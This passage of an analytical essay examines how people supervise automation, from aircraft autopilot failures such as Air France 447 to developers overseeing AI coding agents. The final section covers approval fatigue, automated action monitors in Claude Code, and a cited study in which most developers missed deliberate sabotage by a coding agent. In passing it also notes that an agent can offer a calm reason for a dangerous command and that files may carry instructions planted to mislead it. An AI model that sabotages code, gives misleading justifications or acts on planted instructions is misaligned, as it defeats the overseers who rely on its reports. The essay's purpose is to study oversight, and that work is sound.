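The flight engineer had seen that the engine wasn't responding and told the captain. The crew could also see the airspeed falling. But until about 10:14, the instrument that shows the aircraft's bank looked nearly normal, and the heading had changed by only about 4 degrees. The only clear sign of trouble was the control wheel, which the captain wasn't holding and didn't normally check.

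After that, the bank was plainly visible on an instrument right next to the airspeed indicator, but the captain was concentrating on the airspeed and missed it. At about 10:14:50, he switched off the autopilot to lower the nose faster, and the aircraft rolled over and dived into cloud. The pilots became disoriented and thought their instruments had failed. The captain regained control only when he could see the horizon again, and levelled off at about 9,500 feet. Two people suffered serious injuries.

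The NTSB concluded that the autopilot had "effectively masked" the approaching loss of control. But it said the probable cause was the captain's preoccupation with the engine and his failure to monitor the instruments, and it listed over-reliance on the autopilot as a contributing factor. His training manual recommended trimming the rudder and disengaging the autopilot after an engine failure.

The crew knew what had failed but not how little control the autopilot had left, so Norman is only partly right to list this case among those where a crew was unaware of a developing problem. An alert set to sound when the wheel passed 15 degrees would have gone off by 10:13:10, when the wings were still almost level and at least 100 seconds before the captain took over.

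Masking alone did not make the accident inevitable. The same engine had lost thrust at high altitude on two flights in the previous four days, and those crews restarted it at a lower altitude and continued safely.

### Flight controls that degrade in steps

On a modern Airbus, the pilot's sidestick sends signals to computers, which move the control surfaces. Engineers call the rules that the computers apply a control law. The aircraft has three main laws, and drops to a lower one when it loses data or equipment that the higher one needs:

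- In normal law, the computers limit the pilot's commands. Even if he pulls the stick all the way back, they keep the wings from meeting the air at too steep an angle, which would make the aircraft stall and lose lift.
- In alternate law, some of these protections are gone, including the firm limit that prevents a stall.
- In direct law, the stick moves the control surfaces directly, without such protections.

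This is graceful degradation in practice, since the pilot can still fly the aircraft in every law. But the pilot has to know which law is active, because a pull on the stick that is harmless in normal law can stall the aircraft in alternate law, even though the nose responds to the stick in much the same way in both.

Air France Flight 447 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris on 1 June 2009 with 228 people on board. The captain of the Airbus A330 had left the cockpit to rest, and two copilots were at the controls at 35,000 feet. Ice crystals then probably blocked the airspeed probes, according to the French investigators' statement in AINonline's *BEA Releases Air France 447 Accident Final Report* (2012). The computers, "reacting as designed" in the words of the Flight Safety Foundation, rejected the speed data, disengaged the autopilot and automatic thrust, and switched to a flight control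 mode with fewer protections.

According to the final report by the BEA, the French accident investigation bureau, the autopilot disconnected at 2:10:05, and the speed on the left display soon fell from about 275 knots to 60. The copilot in the right seat took control and raised the nose to 11 degrees within ten seconds. At 2:10:16, his colleague said, "we've lost the speeds", and mentioned alternate law. He then read out the warning messages in a disorganised way and several times asked the pilot flying to descend. The speed on the left display was correct again after 29 seconds.

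At 2:10:51, the stall warning began to sound continuously. The pilot flying kept pulling back, which was the wrong response, and the aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet before it started to fall. Pulling back silenced the warning after 54 seconds, when the speed readings became invalid again, although the aircraft was still deeply stalled. Later, when the pilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning came back. The recordings end at 2:14:28, and everyone on board died.

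AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report* notes that the pilots never mentioned the stall warning. They had no direct display of the angle at which the wings met the air. They may also have had misleading guidance from the flight director, a display that shows the pilot where to steer (AINonline, *Final AF447 Report Suggests Pilot Slavishly Followed Flight Director Pitch-Up Commands*, 2012). Investigators had to reconstruct the flight director's behaviour because the flight recorder had not captured it.

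This failure was obvious in Bainbridge's sense. Both copilots knew within seconds that the autopilot was off and the speeds were wrong, and one of them read out the change of control law. But they didn't have time to work out what it meant for how they should fly. The investigators, quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation, attributed the excessive control movements to surprise and emotional shock at the disconnection.

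The flight controls had degraded by one step, but the autopilot had returned its whole task to the crew at once. The crew might have had an easier job if the autopilot had held the nose and thrust steady for half a minute while the cockpit displayed a message that the airspeed was unreliable. But this is hindsight, and flying through turbulence without reliable speed data has its own risks.

### Gentle decline with a plain announcement

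"Gracefully" describes how the system loses function, and "obviously" describes how people find out. A designer can therefore choose them separately:

| | No clear signal to the crew | Clear signal to the crew |
|---|---|---|
| Function stops at once | The Pan American and Eastern autopilots | The Air France autopilot |
| Function or reserve declines gradually | The China Airlines autopilot | Graceful degradation with an announcement |

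Bainbridge's objection is convincing against systems that fail without alerting the operator. It doesn't rule out a system that degrades gently and alerts the operator when it does, and her own proposal that automation should report unusual changes in the process suggests such a design.

Some of the objection remains, however. An operator may notice when a function stops abruptly, even if no software has detected the fault. If the system carries on smoothly instead, the operator depends entirely on being told that it has degraded, so the announcement has to be more reliable when the decline is gentler.

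The announcement also has to contain the right information. The China Airlines crew already knew which engine had failed, but they needed to know that the autopilot was close to its limit. A useful message would therefore include what has stopped working, what still works, and how much reserve or time is left.

Accidents can't show how much each property matters, because they differ in too many other ways. Bainbridge supports her claim with Wiener and Curry's paper, which relies on accidents and incidents. The United simulator study shows that a subtle failure can go unrecognised for minutes, but Norman gives no comparable figures for an obvious collapse. Kunze's experiment with the heartbeat display is better evidence that announcements help, but it varied only the announcement. To compare gradual with abrupt failure, researchers would have to vary the speed of the failure and keep the announcement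 the same.

Norman planned a formal experiment based on his imagined captain, and meanwhile took part in an informal repeat of the fuel leak in a NASA simulator. The flight engineer again missed the turned control wheel, even though he had read the report of the original incident. One crew is weak evidence, but the result suggests that information in plain view can still fail to alert the crew.

### When the announcement fails

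A system can't report a fault it doesn't detect. Norman thought any competent programmer could make an autopilot report a fuel imbalance or an unusual amount of correction. But to detect that tank 3 is emptying when only tank 2 should be, a monitor with no rule for that case would need a model of how the fuel system works and what the current settings imply. In 1989, Norman wrote that nobody could do this in general.

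The monitor can also signal the wrong fault. Wiener and Curry describe a twin-engine Nord 262 that took off from Los Angeles in 1979. It had a device that sensed a loss of engine power and turned the propeller blades edge-on to the wind to reduce drag, which was meant to stop crews from hurriedly shutting down the wrong engine. A hose in the sensing mechanism broke, and the device turned the blades on the right-hand engine, which had lost no power. The crew then shut down the left engine, which was working, and the aircraft came down in the Pacific with loss of life. The change was abrupt and hard to miss, but the crew still misjudged which engine they could use.

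Many small announcements can be as confusing as none. Wiener and Curry counted 188 warnings and caution alerts on the Boeing 707 and 455 on the larger 747. A single anomaly can trigger many of them, some superfluous or misleading. On Flight 447, the copilot spent seven seconds reading out messages while the aircraft climbed towards a stall. A system that degrades in many small steps could make this problem worse by producing a new message at each step.

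Grouping the steps into a few named modes helps, because ten functions that can each be working or not have 1,024 possible combinations, far more than a pilot could learn, while three control laws are manageable. But a pilot can't tell from a name such as "alternate law" which protections he has lost, so he has to remember them under stress. Norman wanted something closer to the talk between crew members, who mention small oddities as they arise. He admitted that attempts to build this tended to irritate pilots as much as inform them.

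Even a clear message is of little use if the crew has hardly ever flown in the mode it reports. Suppose the flight controls drop to a lower control law once in 50,000 flying hours. A pilot who flies 15,000 hours in a career has about a 1 in 4 chance of ever encountering it in service, so nearly all of the pilot's practice has to come from a simulator.

The Air France copilots had some of this practice. Training records in the BEA report show that both had done a simulator exercise with unreliable airspeed in the previous six months. But the only stall exercise listed for each was part of his initial training on another Airbus, the A320, in 1998 for one and 2004 for the other. According to FlightGlobal, the investigators found that a lack of training in the delicate handling needed at high altitude had "amplified" the problem. Flying's *The Final Chapter* reports that the investigators recommended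 better initial and recurrent training, clearer instrument announcements, and a review of how the stall warning works at very low speeds.

Each additional degraded mode is one more for the crew to practise, and a mode they have never practised may help them less than its designer expects. An airline with limited simulator time might therefore be safer with two or three modes that its pilots know well than with more modes and smaller steps between them. The degradation would be less gradual, but the pilots would be more likely to know what to do at each step.

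## Can the supervisor's task be changed so that it tires people less?

Alarms, graceful degradation and clear messages help when something fails, but even a crew that knows every degraded mode spends most of the flight monitoring a system that works. Other remedies change the monitoring task by giving the supervisor something to do, shortening the watch, checking that the supervisor is looking, or letting the person act while the machine monitors.

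### What researchers recommend

Cabrall, Eriksson and colleagues (2019), in *How to keep drivers engaged while supervising driving automation?*, sorted the proposals into six groups:

- Avoid the supervisory job altogether.
- Reduce it, for example by returning control to the person from time to time.
- Change how it feels, so that people sense more responsibility or uncertainty.
- Train, select or reward the people who do it.
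- Design displays that suit the way people think.
- Tie the information to the surroundings, such as the traffic ahead.

They then searched for research on keeping people attentive in supervisory control and classified 34 publications, most of them from outside driving. The two groups about information each appeared in around 70% of the publications or more. Reducing the job and training people each appeared in about half, changing how the job feels in fewer than 20%, and avoiding the job in fewer than 5%. The three raters agreed on the main group for only six of the 34 publications. The counts reflect how often researchers suggest each approach and don't measure whether it works. A search for ways to keep people attentive is also unlikely to find papers that propose abolishing the job.

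Banks and colleagues studied videos of people using Tesla's Autopilot on the road and saw signs of complacency and excessive trust. In 2018 they suggested abolishing the supervisory role in cars, so that a person either drives or doesn't. Abolishing the role doesn't help where the machine can't yet be trusted alone and the work is too much for a person.

### Ten minutes of manual control

The best-known way to reduce the supervisor's monitoring is to interrupt it with a period of manual work. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) tested this in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, using much the same flight simulation as the earlier experiments on complacency, with a computer again watching the gauges. Participants completed three half-hour sessions. In the middle of the second, one group took over the gauges for 10 minutes and then gave them back to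 the computer. In another group, only people who had been monitoring poorly did this. A comparison group left the gauges to the computer throughout.

Both kinds of handback improved the detection of automation failures afterwards. The experiment covered roughly the 40 minutes after the handback (about 10 minutes of the second session and all of the third), so it doesn't show whether the benefit would last for a shift or how often people would need another handback.

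It also doesn't show why the handback helped. Taking over the gauges may have broken the monotony, as Mackworth's telephone call did, or reminded people what a fault looks like. The handback may also have helped by interrupting the automation's constant behaviour, since people in the earlier experiments caught more failures when the automation's reliability varied.

Selecting people by performance would be difficult outside a laboratory. The experimenters knew which failures a participant had missed because they had planted them. In a real plant, a failure that both the automation and the operator miss does not affect the operator's score, at least until it does damage. A fixed schedule avoids this problem and gives everyone some of the manual practice that Bainbridge wanted.

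### Adjusting the machine's share of the work

Adaptive automation changes its share of the task as the operator's workload changes. *Triggering adaptive automation in naval command and control* describes the goal as keeping that workload within a suitable range, because too little work can do as much harm as too much. The system estimates the workload, takes over a task when the estimate rises above an upper limit, and returns one when it falls below a lower limit.

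An estimate of the operator's workload can come from their performance, from bodily measures such as heart rate, or from a model of how demanding each combination of tasks is. In *Adaptive function allocation for human-machine systems*, Lagu compared performance and heart rate as triggers for handing work to the automation, and also compared handing over a whole function with handing over part of it. Each source has a weakness. Performance may drop only after the operator is already overloaded, heart rate also changes for other reasons, and a model of task demands doesn't account for an operator who slept badly.

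The two limits also have to be far enough apart. Suppose the machine takes over a task when the load passes 70 on some scale and returns it when the load falls below 60, and the task accounts for 20. At a load of 75, the machine takes the task, the load falls to 55, and the machine immediately gives the task back. To prevent this,

upper limit − lower limit ≥ load of the task that changes hands

With limits of 70 and 45, the task would stay with the machine until the other work eased.

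Even well-spaced changes of control add work, because the operator must keep track of which tasks the machine is doing. Cabrall and colleagues describe a 1995 experiment by Scallen and colleagues in which control switched between person and machine every 15, 30 or 60 seconds. People performed better with the shorter cycles, but they worked harder and gave priority to one part of the job. Scallen's group concluded that very short cycles disrupt performance when people have several tasks.

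It may also help if people can predict when they will have to take over. Merat and colleagues (2014) returned control to drivers in a simulator either on a fixed schedule or once the driver had looked away from the road for long enough. Drivers controlled the car better with the fixed schedule. This supports making handovers predictable, but the comparison is uneven because the other method returned control just when the driver was looking elsewhere.

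### Asking the pilot first

The machine could explain its changes, or ask before making them. The US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory tested both in 2025 (Vogl, Atchley and colleagues, 2026, *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*). Twenty-four Army aviators did four tasks at once on a computer: putting out warning lights, answering radio calls, keeping a moving circle on target and balancing fuel tanks. The researchers had software estimate the aviators' workload from the tasks in progress, because estimating it reliably from body signals is still too difficult.

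With forced handoffs, the software took over and returned tasks by itself. With voluntary handoffs, it changed the colour of a switch to suggest a change, and the pilot decided. In half of the sessions, an extra panel showed the estimated workload and the limits that triggered a change. Each pilot flew all four combinations for 10 minutes each, with these average results:

| Panel | Handoff | Rated workload (0–100) | Comprehension (0–1) | Projection (0–1) | Time spent watching the fuel task while it was automated |
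|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | Forced | 61 | 0.70 | 0.21 | 18% |
| No | Voluntary | 62 | 0.85 | 0.36 | 12% |
| Yes | Forced | 62 | 0.57 | 0.72 | 33% |
| Yes | Voluntary | 60 | 0.82 | 0.54 | 14% |

The clearest result is that pilots understood the situation better when they made the handoffs themselves. For example, they had to say which tasks had been automated. A pilot who has just flipped the switch should know that, and anyone taking over needs to know it. However, pilots who made their own handoffs were somewhat worse at reporting what the displays showed when questioned.

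These pilots also spent less time watching the fuel task while it was automated. Vogl and colleagues interpret this as well-founded trust, but a critic could call it complacency, because the automation was designed to perform at only about 80% on that task.

Their conclusion that the panel raised workload is harder to accept, as is their recommendation to leave it off in demanding phases of flight. They base this on a combined score from ten measures, but the pilots' own ratings hardly differed. Only two of the ten measures differed reliably on their own, one for multitasking and one for responding to the lights, and the published averages for both look better with the panel than without it. They also write that pilots predicted events better without the panel, but the averages show the opposite. Either the averages or the interpretation seems to have the wrong sign. The experiment is therefore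 a weak reason to withhold explanations, though the case for asking first doesn't depend on these figures.

### Checking that the driver is looking

Car makers mostly leave the supervisor's task unchanged and check whether the driver is doing it. Around 2017, Cabrall and colleagues compared seven partially automated systems and found that most assessed attention from the steering wheel or the car's position in the lane. Only Cadillac's used a camera facing the driver. Tesla's had the most warning stages. After a first message to hold the wheel, the display began to flash at 2 seconds and the car beeped at 15 and 25 seconds. At 30 seconds the car began to slow down and withdrew automatic steering for the rest of the drive, and at 37 seconds the hazard lights came on. Drivers could meet the system's requirement by keeping a hand on the wheel, which doesn't show where they are looking.

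A warning rule based only on the driver's gaze treats an empty road and a busy junction alike. Pradhan, Crossman and Sypniewski, in *Improving Driver Engagement During L2 Automation*, compared such a rule with a system that also used the driving context. Seven people each made two 15-minute drives in a simulator while doing small tasks on a tablet. The gaze system gave a first warning after 7 seconds of inattention. The context system described upcoming situations on a head-up display, and alerted the driver if they had not looked at the road for 3 seconds in a row during the last 30. An experimenter triggered the alerts by hand.

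With the context system, people looked away from the road more while the car was driving itself (60% of the time, compared with 52%), but they looked at the road more in the seconds before a take-over (77%, compared with 58%). They also reported being more aware of what was coming, and they rated their workload about the same. Because attention is limited, it may be best to save it for the moments that need it.

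The danger is in situations the system can't foresee. A driver who only just meets the rule of 3 seconds in 30 can look away for 27 seconds at a time, during which a car at 100 km/h covers 750 metres. The evidence is also weaker than the significance tests suggest, because Pradhan and colleagues pooled the survey answers from seven people into about 70 comparisons.

A driver who is watching the road may still fail to respond to a hazard. Victor and colleagues (2018), in *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, had people supervise a very reliable automated car on a test track for half an hour. The car in front then changed lanes to reveal a stationary car or a rubbish bag in the way. The drivers had been told about the system's limits, and reminders had kept their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, but 21 of 76 still crashed while looking at the object. Victor's group concluded that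 drivers also have to understand that they need to act. A driver who expects the car to brake may wait too long for it to do so. A camera that tracks only the eyes cannot distinguish this driver from one who is about to intervene.

### Breaks, rotation and test signals

Breaks are the simplest remedy, and a half-hour break fully restored performance in Mackworth's experiment. Cabrall and colleagues suggest that cars could time how long a driver has been supervising and recommend or impose a pause, as many cars already do for long drives. They offer this as a practical starting point but did not test it. The driver could drive manually during the pause, which would give them a break from monitoring while still requiring them to drive.

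Colleagues in a control room can take turns, but a newcomer first has to learn what the process is doing, which took some of Bainbridge's operators 15 to 30 minutes. If two people alternate every half-hour and each arrives 15 minutes early to catch up, each works 45 minutes in every hour and rests for only 15. With a third person, each would work 45 minutes in every hour and a half. Rotation therefore works better for tasks that newcomers can pick up at a glance, such as inspecting separate items, than for a slow process whose history they need to know.

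Another approach is to insert artificial signals, as airport security does when it adds images of weapons to X-rays of real bags. The effect on a cautious supervisor follows from the earlier example, in which failures were 1 in 1,000 cases and the supervisor, with a sensitivity of 3, did best to report only very odd readings. Suppose 100,000 cases include 100 real failures. About 900 test signals would make something worth reporting appear in 1 case in 100, and a supervisor who adjusted to this would lower the cut-off:

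| | Real failures caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Without test signals | 21 of 100 | 7 |
| With about 900 test signals | 49 of 100 | 122 |

The supervisor catches 28 more failures but also raises 115 more false alarms. This is worthwhile if a miss does more than about four times as much harm as a false alarm, and if the supervisor wasn't already allowing for that difference. Test signals also give managers a score for each person's monitoring, which a handback based on performance requires.

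More frequent real failures would have a similar effect on attention, but Bainbridge warned against raising the failure rate for this purpose. Tests are less risky, but people may dismiss a real failure as a test, or be busy with a test when a real failure occurs. A test X-ray image can be withdrawn with a click, whereas a test engine warning in flight could lead a crew to shut down a good engine.

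Rewards and games could also make monitoring more attractive, and monetary rewards have reduced the vigilance decrement in experiments. But Cabrall and colleagues note that many classic experiments found the decrement in young, well-trained and motivated people, so there may be little to gain from motivation alone. They also discuss Norman's suggestion that a car could feel loose and wobbly to the driver while the automation kept precise control. The driver would pay more attention, but the method relies on a deception that could fail once people learned about it.

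### The person acts and the machine watches

Paul Fitts suggested in 1951 that machines should monitor people. The person then does the task and stays in practice, while the machine watches continuously. Automatic emergency braking in an ordinary car works this way.

Cabrall and colleagues cite two simulator studies in favour of such arrangements. Janssen (2016) found that drivers kept their lane better, and accepted the system more readily, when automation served as a backup than when control passed back and forth. Mulder and colleagues (2012) found that drivers steered more steadily and safely with a steering wheel that pushed gently in the recommended direction but left them to complete the movement.

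The reversed arrangement can be safer even if people make more mistakes than machines. In either arrangement,

errors that get through = error rate of whoever acts × share of errors that the monitor misses

Suppose a machine makes an error in 1 case in 1,000 and its human supervisor catches 21% of the errors, as in the earlier example. In 100,000 cases, 79 errors get through. If a person does the task instead and errs ten times as often, but a machine monitor catches 95% of the errors, 50 get through. If the monitor also raises a false alarm in 1% of correct cases, about half of its alarms are real. That share is far higher than when the same kind of monitor watches for very rare faults.

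These figures depend on the machine being able to recognise a human error, which is easier when a car drifts out of its lane than when someone makes a poor diagnosis. The person may also rely on the backup and take less care, which would raise the error rate. The arrangement also loses much of the benefit of automation. The driver gets no relief on a long journey, and the paper mill goes back to a machineman whose corrections are less steady than the computer's. In the air traffic example, the sector would have to shrink from 30 aircraft to the 18 that a controller can handle by hand, unless the software's checking let him work faster.

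## Do these findings hold for people who supervise AI agents?

Many software developers who used to write code while a tool checked it for mistakes now check code written by an AI agent. An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to choose and carry out the many steps of a task, such as searching files, running commands and editing code. In *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 developers who regularly run several agents at once. The developers estimated that they did only 6% of their coding without AI.

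### Approving, following and judging

An agent may ask for permission before it runs a command or changes a file. While it works, it keeps a running record of its reasoning and actions that the person can follow. When it finishes, the person has to judge whether the work is right. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) point out in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that the overseer is usually also the user, who wants the task done.

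Parasuraman's participants could recognise a faulty pointer once they looked at it. An agent's mistake is usually a plausible piece of text or code among many good ones, and often there is no correct answer to compare it with. Checking an agent's output also takes much longer. Long and colleagues cite the AI company Anthropic's estimate that a single request leads to about 12 actions and 3,200 words of output. At a normal reading speed of 238 words a minute, that is more than 13 minutes of reading, or 40 minutes for someone running three agents.

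Most of the developers Long and colleagues interviewed usually ran three agents at once. They missed moments when an agent had stalled or needed an answer, and they lost track of what each session was doing. Long and colleagues then built a tool that helps plan the work and shows which agent is waiting, and tested it with 16 developers, who did short coding tasks with and without it. With the tool, the developers ran 3.3 agents at once at their peak instead of 2.3, completed tasks at a 63% higher rate, and said keeping track took less effort. But they did not feel significantly more in control or better able to redirect an agent, and a supervisor can know which agent needs attention without knowing whether its work is correct.

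Supervising an agent is therefore more like inspecting products or answering alarms than watching Mackworth's clock. The work can still be demanding. *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026) reports that AI help raised the workload of people trying to understand code. The extra load was largely constant across code sizes, and experience with the programming language didn't reduce it. The proposed explanation is that people still had to understand the code, but also had to manage the AI and compare its answers with their own understanding. A practitioner quoted in *The Psychological Costs of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in Software Engineering* (2026) also felt that using AI meant working harder, because they were accountable for the result and so had to read it line by line.

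### Approval fatigue

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* defines approval fatigue as clicking "approve" so often that one stops paying close attention. Users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, accepted 93% of permission requests at the time. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) puts the figure at 97%. The approval rate alone doesn't show that people have stopped reading, because most requests are harmless, and even a perfect reviewer would approve 97% of requests if 97% were safe.

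A better test is to plant a dangerous request and see whether people refuse it. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study, without telling them what the study was measuring. Once in each session, the text of a permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

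This looks like a vigilance decrement. Caution about doubtful evidence doesn't explain the misses well, since the command was clearly dangerous. But each tester saw only one such command, so the early and late figures come from different people. The testers also worked in a test environment, with no project of their own to lose. Anthropic published the result to support a product change that replaces most of the requests with an automated check.

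That check blocked 937 of the 1,053 commands. Of the 116 it missed, the testers caught only 6, about 5%. A person who reviews requests as these testers did would add very little to the check. The testers tended to miss the same commands as the software, so the two were not independent monitors.

Users describe similar habits. For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% skim them, and 21% approve by default. About a third said they had become less careful over time, and people may understate this.

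However, 77% said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain wider privileges. This is a sensible use of limited attention, provided the request shows what the action could affect. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that user review was a factor in 105 of 290 reports of problems. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the request gave too little information. For example, a request to run a script called setup.py looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains.

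*Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) covers the software that connects a language model to files and commands. It recommends putting the software's own warning above the agent's description, because an agent can give a calm reason for a dangerous command. But a warning may not be enough. Long and colleagues cite a study of more than 100 developers in which 94% failed to detect sabotage by a coding agent, and 56% accepted the malicious code even when a monitor explicitly warned them.

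### Mental fatigue at work

People can stop reading approval requests without feeling tired, so approval fatigue is not evidence of mental fatigue. *When Using AI Leads to "Brain Fry"* (Bedard, Kropp and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey that asked 1,488 American workers about fatigue directly. It defines "AI brain fry" as mental fatigue from using or overseeing AI tools beyond one's cognitive capacity.

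Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026) reports that 14% of workers who used AI said they had experienced "brain fry", and that those who used several tools or oversaw several agents were most at risk. Particle News' summary of the survey, *AI brain fry emerges as oversight of multiple AI tools*, reports that people who did a lot of overseeing had 14% more mental effort, 12% more fatigue and 19% more information overload, by their own account, than people who did less.

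These figures can't show that overseeing AI caused the fatigue. People in demanding jobs may both oversee more AI and be more tired, and brain fry is defined as being caused by AI. Brain fry was more common in marketing (26%) than in software development (18%), according to ITPro's *Concerns are mounting over the cognitive impact of AI*. If marketing staff run fewer agents than developers do, which seems likely, overseeing agents is not the only source of the strain. To find out whether tired supervisors miss more errors, researchers would have to plant errors and measure the supervisors' fatigue in the same study.

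### Checking without finding the defect

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) report the most detailed experiment on agent oversight so far in *Looks Fine to Me*. They first interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI, who said they checked less when they were in a hurry, when little was at stake, or once the AI had done well for a while. Some did not notice they had stopped checking until something went wrong, such as the AI citing a nonexistent article.

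In the experiment, 36 people who knew basic Python each completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, had a defect that made an automatic test fail in two, and had a silent defect that the test did not catch in the other two. Participants were told that the test covered only basic functions, and they could read, run and edit the code or question the agent.

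In one task, the code was supposed to keep a running total of a customer's charges, but it ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example would not reveal this error, but a participant who entered a charge and an equal refund would see that the total wasn't zero.

Of the 71 silent-defect tasks with usable results, participants fixed the defect in 28, or 39%. Most failures came after they had made some effort to check:

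| What participants did | Tasks (of 71) |
|---|---|
| Checked something beyond the required test | 65 |
| Examined a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that revealed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it by this route | 26 |

They fixed two more defects in other ways. The largest drop was between the first two rows, where people reran an existing example or asked the agent to "check" its code without saying what to look for. In five tasks, they had the revealing result in front of them but didn't recognise what it meant.

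Participants rarely knew that they had failed. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they left the defect in place, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent an average of 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed the defect and 10.8 minutes on tasks where they recognised it. Heart rate and breathing did not distinguish success from failure, and eye movements did not do so reliably.

These results don't fit complacency or a vigilance decrement very well. Participants did check, and they fixed 51% of silent defects in the second half of the session, compared with 28% in the first. Before the second half, the researchers had shown them how their first three solutions had performed. Participants then checked about as often as before, but their checks were more often relevant.

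One result hinted that participants paid less attention after the agent succeeded. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Only six people contributed to the second figure, and Dissanayake and colleagues treat the difference as suggestive.

The overall success rate of 39% depends on which defects the researchers chose, since success ranged from 8% in one task to 75% in another. The tasks were also short, and two-thirds of them contained a defect. In ordinary work, the agent may be right far more often, which would give people less reason to check for defects. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of silent defects, while beginners fixed 17%. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

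*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) found a similar gap between confidence and accuracy in people who checked an agent's answers to questions. An interface that stated the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped them find errors faster. It also made them more confident but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy.

### Sending a busy operator less to review

*Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability* (Conklin, Gao and North, 2026) proposes a form of adaptive automation for cyber defence. Its example is a submarine technician who helps operate the combat system and also watches a display of security alerts from a network of nearly a thousand nodes. AI software investigates the alerts and writes out its reasoning for him to review. Many alerts come from harmless faults that never clear, so he learns to ignore the display, as we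 would expect from the arithmetic of false alarms.

Their system would estimate the technician's workload from data the submarine already records, without sensors on his body. More than 15 vessels being tracked, or three manoeuvres in the past hour, would count as high load. Separately, the system would estimate exposure to attack, which rises when communication links are active. For each case, it would then choose one of four actions:

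- handle the case automatically and log it
- ask the technician to check the riskiest step
- ask him to review all the reasoning
- send the case to experts on shore, if the submarine can reach them

High workload would keep low-value alerts from him, while high exposure would make the system call him sooner.

The paper describes a design and has no participants or results. Conklin and colleagues call their central claim, that such data predict how well people review, a hypothesis, and they say the thresholds still need calibration. They argue that the conditions that raise the technician's workload also cut him off from outside help. Their rules don't always fit this argument, because they count a submarine running deep as low load even though it can't reach the shore.

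Hiding alerts could make the technician complacent, so the system would keep a record of everything it handled alone and regularly make him review a sample.

### Does oversight degrade the overseer?

Mitchell and colleagues make a stronger claim than these experiments support. They argue that "oversight degrades the overseer", meaning that supervising agents weakens the attention, judgement and skill the job requires. Their position paper draws on other people's data.

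They cite evidence that people use shortcuts to judge AI output. People take a fluent style or citations as a sign of accuracy, and experienced developers assume that an agent will follow its plan and that code is correct if it passes its tests. They also cite evidence on skill and mental engagement. Some studies report that people lose skills after long use of AI, and an early study found weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model.

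Much of the evidence for Mitchell and colleagues' conclusion comes from people who used AI to do a task rather than supervised agents. Taking shortcuts, or having lower brain connectivity while writing an essay, also shows only how people work with AI at the time, not that they have lost an ability. To test the claim, researchers would need to measure how well people find errors before and after months of supervising agents, and compare them with people who kept doing the work by hand. Mitchell and colleagues describe no such test. Their conclusion is plausible given the out-of-the-loop problem and Bainbridge's argument about unused skill, and Dissanayake's results suggest that losing programming skill would matter. But nobody has shown how fast an overseer's skill declines, if it does.

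They also predict that a feedback loop could develop. Developers often train AI systems on people's approval. If tired overseers approve whatever is confident and easy to skim, training could produce more output of that kind, which would be harder to scrutinise.

Mitchell and colleagues answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise, and that agents are changing too fast for people to catch up. The evidence on adaptation is mixed. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that experienced users approve fewer steps but interrupt the agent more often. They may have found a better way to use their attention. In Dissanayake's experiment, though, frequent users of agents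 were no better at finding defects than less frequent users.

Mitchell and colleagues partly agree with another objection, that better explanations and records will solve the problem, but they reply that people seldom study explanations closely and that explanations can be wrong. The interface that raised confidence without improving accuracy supports their reply.

The last objection is that AI systems will become so well aligned with what people want that they won't need oversight. Mitchell and colleagues answer that this relies on advances nobody has yet demonstrated. A weaker version is harder to dismiss, which is that if agents become reliable enough, fewer errors will get through even with poor oversight.

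Their remedies include breaks, rotation, regular work without AI, and asking people to record their own view before they see the agent's. They also suggest planting known errors, which is safe in software if approving a planted error has no effect, as in Anthropic's experiment.

### Agents that stop, ask or only read

Unlike an aircraft, an agent can usually stop and wait. Four of the five systems tested for *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* wait indefinitely for an answer to a permission request. For many tasks, waiting is a minimal risk condition, and it gives the person time to rebuild an understanding of the work. But an agent that halts halfway through moving a database may leave it unusable.

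Claude Code's automatic mode degrades in steps. Software checks the riskier actions before they run. If it blocks one, the agent looks for a safer way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking for manual approval, or shuts down if nobody can answer. Automated monitors can fail, so a session with no blocks doesn't prove that every action was safe.

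The return to manual approval is the weak point. It may come late in a long session, when the testers caught the fewest dangers, and the user may not have followed the work. One engineer in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* typically runs three or four sessions in parallel and checks in only when needed. A series of blocks does give the user a clear warning, though, which an ordinary request doesn't. Anthropic doesn't report how well people review actions after such a fallback.

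An agent could also lose permission to act but keep permission to read. Claude Code already lets the agent read and search files without approval, because doing so doesn't change them. In Salerno's survey, 98% of respondents were more willing to grant read-only access than other kinds. With read-only access, an agent could keep looking for the cause of a problem and prepare a correction for the person to approve. This would be graceful degradation in the wider sense. Reading still has risks, because a file may contain private data or instructions that an attacker has planted to mislead the agent.

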